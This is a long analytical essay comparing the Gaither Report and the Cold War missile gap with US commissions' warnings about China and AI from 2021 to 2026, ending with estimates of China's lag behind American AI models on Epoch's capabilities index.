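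Nixon asked the council to suppose that an attack would kill 40 million people with shelters and 60 million without. He said the United States would be finished either way and the difference would hardly matter to Moscow. Eisenhower agreed that casualties on that scale meant the end of organised life and left "two wounded giants doing nothing". Nixon's point about Moscow is reasonable, since a Soviet leader would be unlikely to consider 40 million American deaths too few. The claim that 20 million more survivors made no difference to the country is much weaker, and nobody at the meeting offered evidence for it. Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, made the obvious reply that a nuclear war might happen despite the deterrent, and then the question would be whether the survivors could rebuild.

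The Budget Bureau's charts showed that the government could pay for the panel's top-priority measures over five years and still have a surplus. Adding shelters would create a deficit of $19 billion, and adding the report's contingency items would raise it to $36 billion. The panel had projected a deficit of about $11 billion for its whole programme. But Saulnier said the economy could bear the cost if the country needed shelters, and the council recorded that money was not the deciding factor. According to the State Department, the council rejected the national shelter programme and in March settled for research and a few prototypes.

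Eisenhower made the military decisions on 24 April. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 363d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that he was doubtful about buying more of the first IRBMs, since by 1960 the country might know enough to scrap some of them. Cutler pointed out that no IRBM or ICBM had yet made a completely successful test flight and urged him to wait for one. Quarles replied that the United States had commitments to NATO, and that 180 missiles was a compromise between the panel's figure and the Pentagon's original 120. Eisenhower gave way, though he said it was not the austerity programme he would have liked.

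In *Presentation to the NSC by Holaday*, the Pentagon's director of guided missiles advised against adapting the Talos anti-aircraft missile to protect SAC's bases from ICBMs. The adaptation would have cost nearly $1 billion for 25 units. He said Nike-Zeus, a purpose-built defence, would probably be much better and be ready only 12 to 18 months later. The table shows where the panel's main requests stood that spring.

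| The panel's request | Position by spring 1958 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers on quick alert, possibly 500 | 150 on 15-minute alert by July 1958, 480 by mid-1961 | Adopted, over three years |
| Bombers spread over more airfields | Money for dispersal facilities, but little hope of using commercial or other military fields | Adopted in part |
| Some radar warning of missiles by early 1959 | Thule due in mid-1960, only site surveys in Alaska and Scotland | Delayed |
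| Interim defence of SAC bases against ICBMs | Faster work on Nike-Zeus instead | Refused |
| 600 ICBMs instead of 80 | 130 | Mostly refused |
| 240 IRBMs instead of 60 | 180 | Adopted in part |
| About 18 Polaris submarines, at least a year early | 5, with production brought forward | Adopted in part |
| More anti-submarine research | About $262 million added for 1959 | Adopted |
| Fallout shelters for the whole country | Research and a few prototypes | Refused |

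The planned ICBM force had already risen from 80 to 130 by January, before the council considered the missile proposals one by one. Sputnik may explain that increase as well as the panel does. The alert is easier to credit to the panel, because Quarles reported on it under the panel's headings. The radar was delayed but still a substantial project. The Thule station cost some $400 million extra and would provide three quarters of the coverage of all three stations.

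Outside the council, the U.S. Air Force also used the panel's recommendation of 600 ICBMs. *ICBM Force Objectives*, a memorandum of 21 February 1958, listed it first among the factors behind the service's own goals. The navy asked for six Polaris submarines on top of the three already authorised and got two. A document at the National Security Archive puts the extra projects of all the services that winter at about $6 billion. At the April meeting, Secretary Dulles asked whether any group in the government ever considered a ceiling on military strength, and said that "enough was enough". Eisenhower thought the Joint Chiefs worried about this constantly, but Dulles was not at all sure they did.

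### How the secret came out

The White House did not confirm that the Gaither group existed until late November, after questions from the press, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences*. On 20 December, six weeks after Eisenhower's remark about secrecy, Chalmers Roberts described the report's contents on the front page of the *Washington Post* under the headline "Secret Report Sees U.S. in Grave Peril". A review posted with the online text of Livingston and Foster gives the headline but misdates the story by a year.

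Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted the president's press secretary, James Hagerty, as saying that some of what newspapers were printing was "completely contrary to the report". But Eisenhower would not publish the text, so nobody outside the government could check his claim. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, compared the report with the evidence he and his staff had given to Johnson's Senate subcommittee in November. He found that the senators had already heard all its significant statements about Soviet capabilities, with a few exceptions, some of them still secret.

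Secrecy therefore did little to keep the intelligence from Eisenhower's opponents in the Senate. It did keep the public from reading the panel's admission that it had "too few solid facts" and from learning that the panel ranked a quicker alert above missile numbers. Publishing the report would also have revealed that SAC's bombers could not get off the ground in time, a serious reason to refuse. Gwertzman (1973) reported in *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S* that Kennedy also refused to publish it when he became president.

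### Kennedy and the missile gap

Senior Democrats took up the issue quickly. Senator Kennedy warned the Senate of a missile gap on 14 August 1958, and two weeks later Senator Symington wrote to Eisenhower about it, in a letter listed by the State Department. Kennedy, Johnson and Symington all sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. That October, as the nominee, Kennedy told a television audience that the Russians were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war" (quoted in Thielmann's article for the Arms Control Association).

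Kennedy had by then received an official briefing, which Day found described in a letter from Allen Dulles to Eisenhower. Dulles spent a little over two hours with Kennedy on 23 July and as long with Johnson, his running mate, on 28 July. He covered Soviet missiles and long-range bombers, Berlin, Cuba, the Congo and much else. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles said that was a matter for the Defense Department, and Kennedy said he hoped to see Secretary Gates.

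So Kennedy had been briefed, contrary to a persistent story, but nobody had told him that the gap was false because nobody in the government yet knew. The letter gives no missile numbers. The agreed estimate at the time of the briefing was that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers in the field by mid-1961, when the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles. Those figures implied a gap even without the air force's higher ones. Thielmann cites a study's claim that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers", but he also concedes that the intelligence agencies had given Kennedy estimates that they later lowered. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the air force while most of Siberia remained unphotographed.

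Kennedy can fairly be blamed for presenting a disputed forecast as settled fact, and for calling missiles the decisive weapons, which left out the bombers, in which the United States was far ahead. Day proposes that historians compare his speeches before and after the July briefing to see whether he toned them down. The October broadcast suggests that he did not. Eisenhower could not rebut him in detail without discussing secret intelligence. Kennedy won by little more than 100,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, a margin so small that the missile gap, like almost any other factor, may have decided the election.

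### Building after the gap had gone

In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House, embarrassed, said it was too early to judge. In March Kennedy asked Congress to raise the number of Polaris submarines from 19 to 29, to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles and to put half of SAC's bombers on ground alert instead of a third. Minuteman was a new ICBM that burned solid fuel, so it could be kept in an underground silo and launched within about a minute of the order.

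The United States did not shrink its missile programme when the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 that September. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II ICBMs, and 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missiles. The Gaither panel, which had expected a Soviet lead, had asked for only 600 ICBMs and about 18 submarines.

The government had defensible reasons to keep building missiles. Those in silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack, which was what the panel had most wanted, and they would replace bombers and early missiles that could not. The Berlin crisis of 1961 also made any cut look dangerous. But these reasons did not explain why the country needed as many as 1,000 Minutemen. The air force wanted many more, while some of Kennedy's advisers wanted fewer. One of them was Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, who had led the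 panel's group on active defence. Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap and promised to restore American strength, so it was hard for him to tell Congress that the country already had enough.

McNamara had directed the build-up, but he later conceded much of the case against it. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that the United States had not known Soviet plans and had prepared for the worst, and that with better information it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He was arguing against a new missile defence at the time, so it suited him to present the arms race as a series of overreactions.

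### What it did in Moscow

Khrushchev responded to Kennedy's first increases on 8 July 1961 by suspending the troop cuts he had announced the year before and raising the Soviet defence budget by about a third. He cited Western military spending, but he was also trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin, which gave him another reason for a show of strength.

Cuba is the more serious case. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. The following spring Khrushchev decided to send medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. The Soviet Union had plenty of these missiles but only a few dozen ICBMs, so this was a quick and cheap way to narrow the real gap. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that his main purpose was to protect Cuba from invasion,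 but also that the missiles would even up the balance of power. Historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered. The American lead seems necessary to the explanation, since a Soviet Union with several hundred ICBMs would have gained little militarily from 40 launchers in the Caribbean.

Khrushchev also resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove as part of the settlement. The panel had asked for more IRBMs overseas, but its request does not seem to have been a direct cause of the Turkish deployment. Holaday's plan of April 1958 did assign a squadron to Turkey, but the additional squadrons never went abroad. France turned down the three meant for it, and the United States eventually deployed four squadrons in Britain, two in Italy and one in Turkey, a total of 105 missiles, all of which the Pentagon's original plan for 120 would have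 covered.

After the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union built ICBMs on a large scale, and by 1970 it had about 1,300 to America's 1,054. McNamara told his San Francisco audience that this was partly a reaction to the American build-up. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, is supposed to have told McCloy after the crisis that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. But the Soviet Union had developed its second generation of ICBMs before Kennedy took office, and Penkovsky had reported that its whole economy was working towards a large force. It would probably have wanted something near equality anyway. The American build-up and the humiliation in Cuba more plausibly affected how fast it built and how large its force became.

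### Was it worth it?

The alarm's best result was the protection of SAC. The April 1958 plan called for a third of the force to be able to take off within 15 minutes by mid-1961, at modest cost. This would have been valuable against Soviet bombers even if the Soviet Union had never built an ICBM. The other gain was Polaris, whose first submarine went on patrol in November 1960, more than two years ahead of the date the panel had complained about. A submarine that an enemy cannot find does not need to fire first, which makes a crisis less dangerous for both sides.

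The panel deserves only part of the credit. SAC had begun to put bombers on permanent alert on 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik, after trials that started the previous year. The navy was independently pressing for Polaris, and Sputnik would have loosened budgets without any secret report. The panel added an order of priority that put the alert first, and a list of recommendations that the council made the Pentagon answer. That probably saved months, perhaps a year or two. If the Soviet Union had deployed 100 missiles by 1960, that time might have mattered enormously. It deployed four, so the alert proved unnecessary, at least against missiles. The alert was still sensible, because in 1958 nobody knew how few missiles there would be, and it cost little.

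The same defence does not work for the 600 ICBMs the panel recommended. Most would have been early Atlas and Titan missiles, which the air force retired by 1965, less than two years after the panel wanted the full force in place. Eisenhower declined to order 470 of the 600 because he doubted first-generation weapons, a caution his critics took for complacency. Quarles put the cost of a missile on a hardened base at about $5 million, so Eisenhower's decision saved at least $2.3 billion.

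The charge that alarm crowded out restraint has some support in the council's own records. On 6 January 1958, before it turned to the Gaither Report, the council considered Stassen's proposals for a two-year halt to nuclear tests, with 8 to 12 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union, and for zones of inspection against surprise attack. According to the National Security Council (1958), Dulles said he might support them if he looked only at the technical and military side, but he thought it a very wrong time for concessions, when "everybody was looking for signs of weakness in the United States". Alarm thus helped defeat a proposal that might have reduced the danger of surprise attack, though there were other obstacles. The Joint Chiefs opposed the plan, Dulles doubted that NATO would accept the zones, and Eisenhower thought that NATO might break up if the United States agreed with Moscow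 to stop testing before Congress had changed the law on sharing atomic information. The alarm delayed a halt to testing by only months. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped before the end of the year, and the halt lasted until 1961.

Historians and officials have judged the report differently depending on which of its consequences they considered. In its 1976 foreword, the Joint Committee on Defense Production found almost no immediate effect beyond a slight rise in spending. It blamed the later growth of the arsenals for "a dynamic arms competition", in which fear of the other side's future superiority worked like a ratchet. Thielmann treats the missile gap as the first in a series of false alarms throughout the cold war. Snead credits the panel with more influence on both Eisenhower's and Kennedy's decisions. The committee's finding of little immediate effect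 undervalues SAC's alert, which cost too little to stand out in a budget. Its judgement about the arms competition is harder to dismiss, though the panel shares responsibility with the intelligence agencies, the air force and Kennedy's campaign.

Any estimate of the harm the alarm did depends on two guesses about what would have happened without it. The first is that Kennedy would have built a smaller force if he had not run on the missile gap. McNamara's speech and the resistance of Wiesner and others make this likely, though a few hundred fewer Minutemen is more believable than 1,000. The second is that the Soviet Union would have built a smaller force in response. Its leaders had tolerated being behind for a time in 1958 and 1959, but after Khrushchev fell in 1964, his successors were much less willing to economise on missiles and might have built most of them anyway.

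## What have American commissions said about AI and China?

The commissions that have warned Congress about AI and China since 2021, unlike the Gaither panel, publish most of what they write, so critics can check their evidence within hours.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body, issued its final report in March 2021. It gave Congress a date, a budget and a long list of reforms. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is permanent and reports every year. In November 2024 it called for a national race to build AI that outperforms people at everything, which was more ambitious than the NSCAI's proposals, but it gave no date or budget. By November 2026 the USCC was concentrating on chips, data and the Chinese models that Americans download.

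### The AI commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act of August 2018 to advise on how the United States should develop AI for its national security. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice-chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. The other 13 members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's chief scientist and the head of AI at Google's cloud business.

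The commissioners wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They judged that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, and that it could overtake the United States as world leader within ten years if trends did not change. Part of their evidence was China's 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A published target is better evidence of what a government wants than of what it will achieve. American analysts had earlier put too much weight on Khrushchev's announcements about missiles, which were similarly limited as evidence of what the Soviet Union would achieve.

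The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It asked Congress to double federal spending on civilian AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, for a total of $62 billion over the five years. It also wanted at least $8 billion a year for defence research on AI, and separate support for making chips in the United States. The civilian and defence research spending would have come to $40 billion in 2026, a little over 0.1 per cent of national output, compared with 2.4 per cent in the most expensive year of the Gaither panel's proposals.

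The prediction about China's lead runs until 2031, so nobody can judge it yet. China had not overtaken the United States by the end of 2026, when the strongest publicly available models were still American. But the commission had said only that China could take the lead if trends continued. Such a warning is hard to refute even after 2031, since the commission's members can always say that the United States changed course in time. The 2025 deadline was a target for American officials, so it can't be used to judge whether the commission was right about China.

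Critics objected to the commission's members and to its secrecy. Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft had all competed for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and Schmidt invested in AI companies while he was chairman. The commission proposed that the government provide academic researchers with computing power, much of which would probably come from the cloud companies. The commission met behind closed doors, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for its records, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public.

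The members' interests are easier to see here than on the Gaither panel, which included few people from the companies that would have built its missiles. Having those interests doesn't mean the members gave bad advice. University researchers were short of computing power, and it would have been hard to find people in 2018 who understood commercial AI and had no stake in it. But the members' companies stood to gain if Congress believed the country was losing its lead, which was a good reason to hear the evidence in public from the start.

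### The request of 2024

The USCC, by contrast, was created to watch both China and the executive branch, according to Michael Kuiken, one of its members. He explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress set it up in 2000, while deciding whether to grant China normal trade relations. The law requires it to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. It is therefore well placed to notice a Chinese threat, but it has no particular duty to ask whether a technology is also dangerous in American hands.

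The leaders of the two parties in Congress choose the commission's twelve members. In 2024 most were former officials and congressional staff, some were specialists on China and trade, and none was an AI researcher. Jacob Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. Kimberly Glas ran the textile manufacturers' trade association.

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

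The two halves of that definition set different standards. A system that matched an ordinary person at every mental task would meet the first but not the second. The programme's managers would need to know which standard applied to tell whether they had succeeded. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem, because its managers could test whether a bomb exploded.

The commission asked for two specific measures. The first was authority and funding for the government to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally provides money a year at a time, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay for itself. A long government contract gives the company an assured customer and makes it easier to borrow.

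The other measure was a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings that the Pentagon can attach to an order. A supplier has to fill a DX order before lower-rated orders and those of any private customer, and its own suppliers have to give the order the same priority. The rating works because the Pentagon gives it to very few programmes. The commission wanted it for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase that could cover chips, memory, servers, cooling equipment and electrical transformers. If the Pentagon applied it that widely, AI companies could get transformers ahead of hospitals and electricity companies, and the rating would not determine which AI company came first.

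The commission set no budget or deadline. Nor did it say who would own the resulting system, whether the work would be secret, or how anyone would control a machine more capable than its makers. When Axios asked about this in February 2025, Kuiken said the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been contracts with industry. But in the Manhattan Project the government owned the factories and the bombs, and the army was in charge. The commission's text would fit either a programme of that kind or a large subsidy for companies that kept what they built.

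Members' outside commitments may well have influenced which recommendations reached the top of the commission's list. Helberg's connection with Palantir raises the suspicion that the AGI request was written for contractors, and Glas's association had campaigned for the second recommendation, to end the duty-free import of online purchases worth less than $800. But Kuiken told Axios that the AGI proposal came from him, and he had spent his career on the Senate staff. A simpler explanation is that he believed AGI was coming and wanted his own government to have it first.

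All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on the whole volume, which also covered matters such as Hong Kong and unsafe consumer goods. It is therefore unclear how many would have supported an AGI programme on its own. The intelligence agencies of the 1950s gave readers a better idea of how much they agreed, because they recorded their dissents beside the disputed figures.

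### Was China racing?

On the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission had not shown this. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter the request came from, listed the commission's main findings on AI, and most of them favoured the United States. The United States led the world in AI models and total computing power, and together with like-minded countries it had the advantage in the advanced chips that AI requires. Each country had some advantages in data. China was making rapid advances and large investments, but it was having "mixed success" across the main parts of the competition.

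The commissioners did find the two countries "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies overall, but that average included batteries and electric vehicles, in which China was clearly ahead. Just as a satellite's weight was a poor measure of a missile's accuracy, the average is a poor measure of where the two countries stand in AI.

Their evidence on Chinese intentions was mainly historical. They described Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and later state programmes that supported supercomputers and quantum communication. They also cited a *South China Morning Post* claim that China had met or exceeded 86 per cent of the targets in its 2015 industrial plan. This is reasonable evidence that the Chinese government can organise a large technical effort and often gets results. But it is an estimate of capability, like the figure of 500 Soviet missiles, and a reader would need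 other evidence to conclude that China had begun such an effort on AGI.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the report that same day. In nearly 800 pages he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He pointed out that China's 2017 plan set targets for the size of its AI industry that suggested ordinary industrial growth, and that the plan also promised laws and ethical rules for AI. He compared the episode to the missile gap.

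Lovely also found mistakes that a specialist would have caught. The commission's report referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, a "closed model". These errors suggest that few people with technical knowledge read the draft, but they have little bearing on what China was doing. Lovely's use of the 2017 plan also has a weakness, because the plan was seven years old and Chinese leaders could have changed their minds about the prospects for AGI since then, as most people who follow AI had. His strongest point is that the commission published no evidence of a Chinese race, even though it had a staff, held six hearings with 59 witnesses and received classified briefings. He did not claim that this proved there was no race.

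The commissioners could have cited some evidence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, had said in interviews that AGI was his company's goal. In January 2025, two months after the report, DeepSeek released R1, a model close enough to the best American ones to alarm Washington. But "China" in Helberg's sentence could mean Chinese companies or the Chinese state. If it meant the companies, he was partly right, though American companies were pursuing the same goal with far more computing power and without a Manhattan Project. A Chinese state programme would have been a much better reason for an American one, but nobody had produced evidence that it existed.

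The commissioners' defence relied very little on evidence about China. Kuiken told Axios that he had advised his colleagues to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was. He said the country should not wait for intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, then the vice-chairman, said he would worry more if the country were complacent while China surged ahead.

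This is a serious argument for insurance. If the first country to build AGI gained a lasting advantage, as the commissioners believed, even a modest chance of a hidden Chinese programme might justify a large American effort. DeepSeek's success made the assumption of surprise look wise. But no discovery could count against the argument. Evidence of a Chinese programme would support a race, and so would the absence of evidence, since China might be hiding one. The analysts who looked for Soviet missile bases between 1958 and 1961 reasoned similarly, but they lowered their estimates when they found nothing. Kuiken's remarks also make it unlikely that the commission was relying on secret proof, since someone who has such proof does not usually argue for acting without waiting for it.

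The commission left out the drawbacks of racing as a form of insurance. A race would take money, and it might persuade China to start racing too, which would create the danger the policy was meant to guard against. China does not seem to have reacted that way quickly. In April 2026, seventeen months after the commission called for a race, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified at a House committee hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge." He did not think that Beijing had entered such a race. He said that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool, and he described a broad effort that ran from chips and computing to models and applications. He is one expert, and he was describing the aims of officials, which could change or could differ from those of company founders.

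The Manhattan Project is a warning on this point. The scientists who urged Franklin Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Late in 1944, American investigators in captured Strasbourg found papers showing that the German project was small and far behind. The American project continued anyway. Its supporters could rightly say that nobody could have known in 1939 how little progress Germany would make, and the commissioners' best argument is that they face the same uncertainty.

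### Export controls, quantum computers and a secret annex

The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations, and the commissioners again picked out ten. They published nine of the ten, and none called for an AGI programme. The other, ranked second, is in a classified annex and concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so the request for an AGI programme may have survived there. Four of the twelve commissioners had left since the previous report, including Helberg and Glas, but Kuiken had stayed.

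The commissioners now put enforcing existing rules first. They wrote that China and Russia were evading American export controls and sanctions, and that responsibility for stopping them was split among the departments of Commerce, the Treasury, State and Defense. They proposed combining the relevant offices into a single body with its own investigators and access to intelligence, reporting to one cabinet member or to the president.

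The commissioners proposed renting out the most advanced AI chips instead of selling them. Once a Chinese company buys a chip, the United States cannot control how it is used or who gets it next. Chinese customers would be able to use permitted chips above a certain level of performance only over the internet, in data centres run by licensed companies. Those companies would have to check their customers' identities and report suspected military use or espionage, and they could cut off anyone who broke the rules. The commissioners also wanted tracking technology in exported chips and rewards for people who reported smuggling.

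The weakness of renting is that a Chinese laboratory can train a powerful model on a rented chip just as well as on one it owns. The commission had warned in 2024 that cloud computing increased the danger of advanced computing power "leaking" into China. Its 2025 proposal was to monitor that access and be able to shut it off. This would help against military users who could be identified, but it would do much less to preserve a general American lead in AI unless the government also limited how much computing power Chinese customers could rent.

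The commissioners now applied the language of a race to quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. A large enough one could break much of the encryption that protects banking and government communications. The commissioners asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 and to provide "significant funding", again without giving a figure.

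The commissioners were more open this time about what they did not know. For the purposes of the recommendation, they wrote, the commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding where the work is and how far it has got. Kuiken had explained the thinking behind the AGI request in an interview, but here the commissioners stated their assumption in the text, where members of Congress could judge it. It is also more plausible than the assumption about AGI, because any intelligence service would want such a machine and have good reason to conceal it. The defence against it, new kinds of encryption, is worth having whether or not China is close.

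Another temporary commission had by then issued a warning much like the NSCAI's. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, led by Senator Todd Young, reported in April 2025 that China was close to dominating biotechnology after making it a priority for twenty years. It said the United States had to act within three years and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. Eric Schmidt was a member of this commission too. The table compares what the three commissions asked for.

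| Commission and date | Main goal | When the danger comes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025, much more research | China could lead within ten years | $32 billion a year for civilian research by 2026, $8 billion a year for defence research |
| USCC, November 2024 | Race to AGI and acquire it | No date | No sum |
| Biotechnology commission, April 2025 | Keep the lead in biotechnology | Next three years decisive | At least $15 billion over five years |
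| USCC, November 2025 | "Quantum First" by 2030 | Before a rival can break current encryption | No sum |

The temporary commissions gave dates and sums, as the Gaither panel had, but the permanent one, the USCC, did not. This probably reflects how they work more than how sure they were. A temporary commission has a couple of years and one subject, and can draw up a budget, while the USCC produces about thirty recommendations a year on subjects ranging from medicines to Taiwan. As a result, the most ambitious of the four requests was also the least specific. Congress could compare the Gaither panel's $44 billion with the budget and argue about it, but the USCC gave it no comparable figure in 2024.

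### Models, chips and data in 2026

In 2026 the commission described how China might gain the lead without building the most capable model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper from March, notes that Chinese companies release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This makes AI cheap to install in factories, warehouses and robots. The machines then produce data about the physical world that isn't on the internet, and engineers can use it to improve the next models. China has more factories than any other country, so its advantage could grow with each round. The staff thought this might happen even if American models kept their "technical superiority on benchmarks", the standard tests of AI.

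The commission returned to this in August with a report on data. The report argued that China was treating data as a strategic national asset and that this could give China an advantage in AI, according to Chen's Reuters story, *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage* (2026). *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile retelling of the Reuters story by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), gives more of the argument. The commission believed that the leading American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data from businesses and machines that no web crawler can reach. Chinese companies had begun listing their private datasets for sale on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing.

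This argument is better than the one from 2024 because it explains how China would gain and identifies something observable. If it is right, Chinese robots and industrial software should pull ahead of American ones over the next few years. It is less clear that records from a car factory help much with a general model that writes software or proves theorems, which is where most of the American lead lies. An advantage that does not show up on benchmarks is also hard to measure, so the commission would need to say what evidence would persuade it that the loop was not working. In 2024 it had found that each side had certain advantages in data. Its new thesis was much stronger, but the commission still said only that China "could" benefit.

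In July a delegation of commissioners visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the commission's first official trip to China since 2019. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), Schriver, now the chairman, said they had gone "to test our analysis against the ground truth". Kuiken, now vice-chairman, said it was "itself a data point" that they had failed to get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies.

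A refusal to meet the commission is weak evidence that a company has a secret AGI project, because a company without one would also refuse after the commission had spent years recommending restrictions on Chinese technology. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, made this point in comments quoted by Guancha. He said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy and sees more risk than benefit in letting executives talk to it frankly. The visit was still an improvement on 1957, when no member of the Gaither panel could have asked to see a Soviet missile factory.

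The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on how China is "turning data into assets and ammunition" and another on its attempt to control the "AI stack", all the layers of the technology from the silicon wafer to the finished model. This picture of Chinese policy is close to the one Chan gave Congress in April, and very different from a race to a single machine. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations.

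The commission wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone could use Chinese open-weight models for purposes such as running critical infrastructure, national security work or handling sensitive personal data. It also wanted companies to disclose more about where their models come from. The disclosure rule may prove more useful. A model that a company runs on its own computers does not need to send anything to China, so the risk to data depends heavily on how the company has set it up. But a customer cannot judge that risk without knowing that the product contains a Chinese model.

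The commission proposed that exporters of advanced AI chips to China should have to certify that the sale would not use up manufacturing capacity needed in the United States. The certificate would cover the most advanced wafers, the fast memory that AI chips require, and the specialised packaging that joins the two. All of these are scarce, so a chip made for a Chinese customer may well mean one fewer for an American. The test would protect American supply, but it would not by itself limit what a Chinese laboratory could do with the chips that passed it, and exporters could meet it easily once chips became plentiful.

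The data programme would coordinate how the federal government manages its data and counts it as an asset. Companies that trade in personal information would need people's consent to sell it. Even with consent, they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. Parts of this would be worth having for privacy alone.

Radio Free Asia's summary covers AI, chips and data in some detail but mentions no AGI programme. The request for one, which headed the list in 2024, is therefore almost certainly no longer at the top, though it could survive in a lesser recommendation or a classified one. Kuiken, who wrote the request, was still on the commission and had since become vice-chairman, so his departure cannot explain the change. He may have concluded that American companies were already racing to AGI with their own money. In August, according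 to Guancha, he told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national strategy for data.

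## How much of the American lead in AI is left, and how well can it be measured?

In July 2026 the best Chinese AI model was four or five months behind the most capable public American models on the research group Epoch AI's index. On a narrower index it was less than two months behind. In November the strongest public models were still American, and American companies had far more computing power. Chinese companies had the best open-weight models and usually charged less.

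Evaluators can download a Chinese model and test it, which no American could do with a Soviet missile in 1957. They therefore know much more about what the rival already has than the analysts of the missile gap did. They are less sure how much of it China could have built alone, and they cannot learn from tests what Chinese leaders want.

### Turning a score into months

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that psychologists developed for examinations. The method gives each model an ability, *a*, and each task a difficulty, *d*. In its simplest form, the chance that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). This chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability grows. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The method accounts for how hard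 each test is and can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

The Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch scored it at 157.3. The best American score was then 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap of 5.15 points equalled 4.4 months of progress. The release dates give a similar answer. An American model released on 5 February scored 156.2 and another released on 5 March scored 158.6, so the United States passed Kimi K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months before Kimi K3 appeared.

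The decimals suggest more precision than the data allow. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which means the model could have been anywhere from about seven months behind to about three.

The table applies the method based on release dates to some of the leading Chinese models since 2024, using Epoch's scores.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | When American models passed that score | Lag in months |
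|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | By March 2023 | About 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | September to December 2024 | 1 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | March to April 2025 | About 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June to August 2025 | 6 to 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November to December 2025 | 5 to 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February to March 2026 | 4 to 5 |

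China's lag shrank sharply in 2024, grew again during 2025 and then shrank by two or three months in the first half of 2026. Extending the trend in the first two rows would have put China ahead by the spring of 2025. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

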